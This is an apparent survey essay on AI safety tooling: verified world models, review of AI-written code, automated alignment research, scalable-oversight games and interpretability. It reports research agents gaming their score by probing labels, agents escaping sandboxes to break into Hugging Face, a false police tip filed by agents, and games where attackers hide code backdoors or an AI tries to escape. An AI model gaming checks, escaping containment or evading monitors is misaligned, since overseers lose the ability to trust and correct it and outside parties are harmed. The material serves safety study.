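Suppose the world model assumes the robot can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared, so that it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. An AI writes a controller that brakes 1.2 metres from a person, and the verifier proves it safe. Then someone spills water on the floor, and the deceleration falls to 1 metre per second squared. The robot now needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 1.3 metres per second. The proof contains no error, but the world model it relies on left out wet floors.

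Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and that where details are uncertain it should include more possibilities than will actually occur. Here the model could include any braking power from 1 to 2. The verifier would then reject the first controller and accept one that brakes 2 metres away. The drawback is a more cautious robot, and somebody still has to think of wet floors, or at least choose a range wide enough to include them.

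This answer seems good for a robot with one job in a controlled building, but much less convincing for a general assistant. Whether chemistry advice causes harm depends on what the reader does with it, so the world model would have to cover human behaviour. Allowing for everything a reader might do would rule out most useful answers. Writing the specification would be just as difficult, because nobody can yet define harmlessness for a language model.

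*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research direction but notes that sound models of physical laws are still hard to build. It also describes a less ambitious route, where an AI writes part of what it has learned as ordinary verified code. This would suit some skills better than others. For example, a physicist could write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that captures exactly how they recognise their mother's face.

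The world model was still the weak point in early 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models of their surroundings that can be formally analyzed. It cites early results in which researchers could measure how far a simplified model departs from the original, but presents the whole approach as a vision. AI's progress at proof has mainly improved the verifier, which can't correct a wrong world model.

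### How much AI-written code gets verified

Most AI-written code goes through tests and code review, and review is under strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output, measured as code changes per developer, roughly doubled by the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

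Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat, so quality did not visibly drop, though these measures count only the faults that somebody noticed.

Open-source projects show a similar lack of scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In another large sample, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines than before, whether or not the changes were made with AI.

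Nobody seems to have counted how much AI-written code comes with a proof. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues wrote that only a tiny fraction of all software was formally verified, because verification took much more human labour than programming. Serbanuta and colleagues have used their verifier commercially since June 2026, on code for the Solana blockchain.

The price of proofs no longer explains the shortage. Data from He and colleagues cover 196,212 code changes at one company over 28 months. If each change had needed ten proofs at the average VeriContest price of $1.35, the total would have been about $2.6 million, or $118 per developer per month. This estimate assumes the company's code resembles contest problems, which it doesn't. The benchmark programs are mostly single functions that take an input and return an output. Ganguly and colleagues had to leave out programs that keep information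 between calls, along with common features such as hash tables. The company has about 6.5 million lines of code in Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go, which the tools that translate Rust into Lean can't read.

Somebody would also have to read the specifications. In VERINA, the median program has nine lines and the median specification has four, so a reviewer who trusted the proofs would still have almost half as much to read, in a language that few programmers know. The saving is very large only when a short statement covers a lot of work, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. This is true of some programming, such as when an AI rewrites a program to run faster and the specification can be that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one. But He and colleagues found that the additional changes at the company were weighted towards new features and bug fixes, where the old program can't serve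 as the specification because its behaviour has to change.

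## Do safety tools come with capability gains or need separate work?

More capable models have made proofs about programs easy to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends to other safety tools. Some expect capability gains to deliver much of what people need, and would reserve separate work for the rest. Others expect capable AI to do the safety research, or to oversee other models and improve along with them. Still others think capabilities could outpace the tools. Some evidence supports each view. Overall, capability gains have helped most where someone first built a way to use them or a reliable score to aim for.

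### Work on what scale won't solve

About half the safety benchmarks in the Center for AI Safety's safetywashing study rose with general capability, so the center argues that researchers who work on those properties may be spending effort on something developers will deliver anyway. The center, a nonprofit, advises researchers to measure each property's correlation with general capability first, then work on properties with low or negative correlations, because those problems will probably remain in later models. It calls this a "bitter lesson" argument, after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

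The advice matters most if AI one day speeds up AI research so much that safety teams have only months to work and a small share of the computing power. Working on gains that were coming anyway would waste that time and computing power. The center also distrusts theory as a guide to which gains will come anyway, because intuitive arguments had predicted its measurements poorly.

One weakness of this approach is that the correlations change. The center noted that truthfulness tests had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and it expected a similar change for sycophancy, which got worse with capability in 2024. A team that chose its project from the 2024 results could find a few years later that its problem was going away as models scaled, or that a property it had expected scaling to improve had stopped improving.

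Timing is a more serious problem. Probes, for example, become more accurate only gradually as models grow. Suppose a company needs to halve a probe's error before it can trust its agents with payments. Scale will bring that improvement, but too late if the agents are already handling payments.

The line between safety problems that scale solves and those it doesn't is also less fixed than the argument suggests. Models of every size were poor at describing their own activations until Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter for each. After this separate work, the descriptions improved with model size. The center's own ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, and training the adapter is a good example.

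### Let capable AI do the research

Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety*. In the capability loop, AI does more and more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them learn to use more capable AI safely. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. If AI labour made capability research ten times faster while safety research stayed at human speed, each year of safety work would have to cope with ten years of capability progress at the old pace. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives much the same reason for automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

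The best time to do this would be what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given the safeguards in place. Carlsmith accepts that this period may never occur or may pass too quickly to be useful.

Other serious objections are that people may be unable to evaluate the AI's work, that the AI may sabotage safety research in particular, and that any AI capable enough to help may also be capable of escaping control. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group very pessimistic about AI, held in early 2024 that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting the problem. Carlsmith replies that this would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

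A commenter on the essay applied the evaluation problem to interpretability. An AI might produce a subtly wrong theory of how AI minds work, and people might not notice. But the commenter also thought a dangerous error would be hard to hide in a compact theory that kept making correct predictions.

How good AI already is at research depends on the task. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided what to try, and a second AI wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

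compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needed 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models have been reaching a good result much sooner, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, with scores relative to the experts' doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions.

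Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, reliable scores, which much of safety research lacks. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four tasks:

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their own scores. Still, the drops suggest that models do worse without a score to aim for. They were proportionally similar for the older and newer models, so they don't suggest that models improve more slowly on such tasks.

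A difference in experimental habits may matter as much. The humans who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This habit would be damaging in safety research, where noisy scores and small panels have already produced apparent trends that vanished with more data.

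### What automated safety research has achieved

AI agents have done very well on safety problems that come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

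For example, if a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and a strong student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels but would reach 80% with correct ones, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The gains only partly carried over to other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. A third idea made no clear difference when they tested it in Anthropic's production training.

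The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to submit the same answers twice with a single label changed and compare the scores, which revealed the correct label without any research. On math problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher.

In a later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the improvements held on a further benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

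The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers proposed any. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because fixes can be tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a person. They consider automation riskier for problems such as finding out what a model really knows, where people checking an agent's work could miss its mistakes.

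Results so far are much less promising for work without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best model was less than two standard deviations above chance.

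The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs they felt confident about afterwards. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it was uncertain whether good judgement on research that is easy to verify will carry over to research that isn't.

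Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a related weakness outside safety research. They had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short of it on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that differs from the published work isn't necessarily worse.

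A badly chosen metric could mislead interpretability research. Natural language autoencoders that wrote almost entirely false text reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, so an AI agent told to improve reconstruction could produce explanations that are fluent, detailed and wrong. Auditing games are a better target because the researchers know which flaw they planted. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. If they are right, designing these tests is the separate work that capable AI makes most valuable.

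### Let overseers improve too

Even if AI doesn't take over safety research, stronger models could still make better monitors. Whether this is enough depends on how fast monitors improve compared with the models trying to get past them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

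overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had models play four games, each with an overseer and an attacker who tries to defeat the oversight. From the results they gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role. They then fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with a model's general rating on LMArena. The last column below shows the overseer's estimated chance when the attacker's general rating is 400 points higher:

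| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general capability | Overseer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The others are close to the 9% that an ordinary Elo game would give.

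These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage against attackers of equal general ability, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. Against an attacker 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps together 6%. In this example, smaller steps help only if overseers start with an advantage.

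The case for relying on AI overseers rests on the third column of the table. If the overseer and the attacker both improve by x points in general ability, the overseer's advantage changes by:

(overseer's gain per point − attacker's gain per point) × x

In three of the four games, overseers would gain ground if both sides improved equally. The exception is Backdoor Code, the game most like checking an AI agent's code. Stronger attackers did better there because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. That advantage should run out once nearly all their backdoors work.

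The games differ greatly from real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to play the attacker, and overseeing them may differ from overseeing a model with its own reasons to deceive. Their debaters always argued against each other, but real ones might cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers also fitted their lines to models available in early 2025, and the lines may not extend to the models of late 2026.

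Another hope is that a weak overseer could be good enough to train a strong model. Burns and colleagues introduced this idea, called weak-to-strong training, in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the question as whether a strong pretrained model can exceed the abilities of the weaker model whose labels it learns from. This could work if the strong model already has the abilities the task requires and the labels only have to indicate which ones to use. The weak model's occasional mistakes would then matter less.

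The student can also learn its teacher's mistakes, especially consistent ones. If a teacher always prefers confident answers, the student can learn to sound confident instead of being right. Researchers can measure this in experiments because they have the correct answers. But the method is meant for models whose work nobody can grade, and researchers couldn't calculate the recovered gap for those models.

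### A race between tools and capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought extremely capable AI systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for humanity not to understand how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also supported controls on chip exports, partly because they might give interpretability more time. Pachocki's later proposal to limit pretraining loss until monitoring catches up would likewise slow capability gains to give safety work more time.

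Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that interpretability alone won't be reliable enough. Current tools miss features and make errors, so a search that finds no deception can't show there is none. Nanda didn't think studying behaviour alone would be reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

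Their disagreement is largely about what interpretability has to achieve. If it has to catch nearly every deceptive model by itself, the evidence since then favours Nanda. In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools on average lowered an agent's success on the models that hid their behaviour best. A mediocre tool can still help as an extra layer if it fails in different cases from the others. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems miss only 4% together if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. A model that recognises tests could defeat several behavioural checks at once, so a check on its activations might add more than its own accuracy suggests.

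DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

Henry connects this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and had no access to the main model involved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's.

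A tool that already existed might have helped more, but it wasn't running at the time. OpenAI reported that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Keeping pace with capability would therefore require developers to run good safety tools as well as invent them.

### Who pays for legible models

Developers have strong commercial reasons to build some safety tools. A business that uses an AI agent wants it to make fewer mistakes, to know when it is unsure, and to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. It usually benefits much less directly from researchers being able to read the agent's activations, though there are exceptions, such as a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. In general, the market is likely to reward tools that make the product better and to underfund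 those that mainly protect other people.

The cost of keeping a model legible ranges from small, for Guide Labs' concept module, to prohibitive, for OpenAI's sparse models. Making a model easier to monitor by using a smaller one that reasons for longer falls in between. If one company accepts such a cost and its rivals don't, it has to charge more or earn less. A decline in monitorability doesn't necessarily stop a release, since GPT-6 Astra was released despite one.

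Competitors could share the burden by agreeing on common standards. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to Korbak and colleagues' paper, so there is some agreement across rival companies that readable reasoning is worth preserving. But the paper doesn't bind any of the companies.

AISI concluded that developers can already take practical steps, such as preserving current ways of overseeing models and investing in newer techniques as a fallback. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If such models turn out to be cheaper or more capable, developers will give up more by keeping a voluntary commitment to readable text.

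A law could impose the same burden on every company it covers. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They cite several incidents from 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. After such an incident, people need to establish what the agent was trying to do and who is responsible, which is much harder if the agent left no readable record of its reasoning.

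Most current safety practice is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of these practices legal requirements.

Legislators would also have to define legibility precisely enough to enforce it. A minimum monitorability score would be simple to state, but the score depends on which monitor reads the reasoning, and a developer could train its model to score well on the official monitor. It would be easier to require developers to test each release with the same monitor they used for the previous release, publish the results and keep the reasoning records, though this would only expose a decline in monitorability, not prevent it.

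A legibility rule with the same computing threshold as California's and New York's laws would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.
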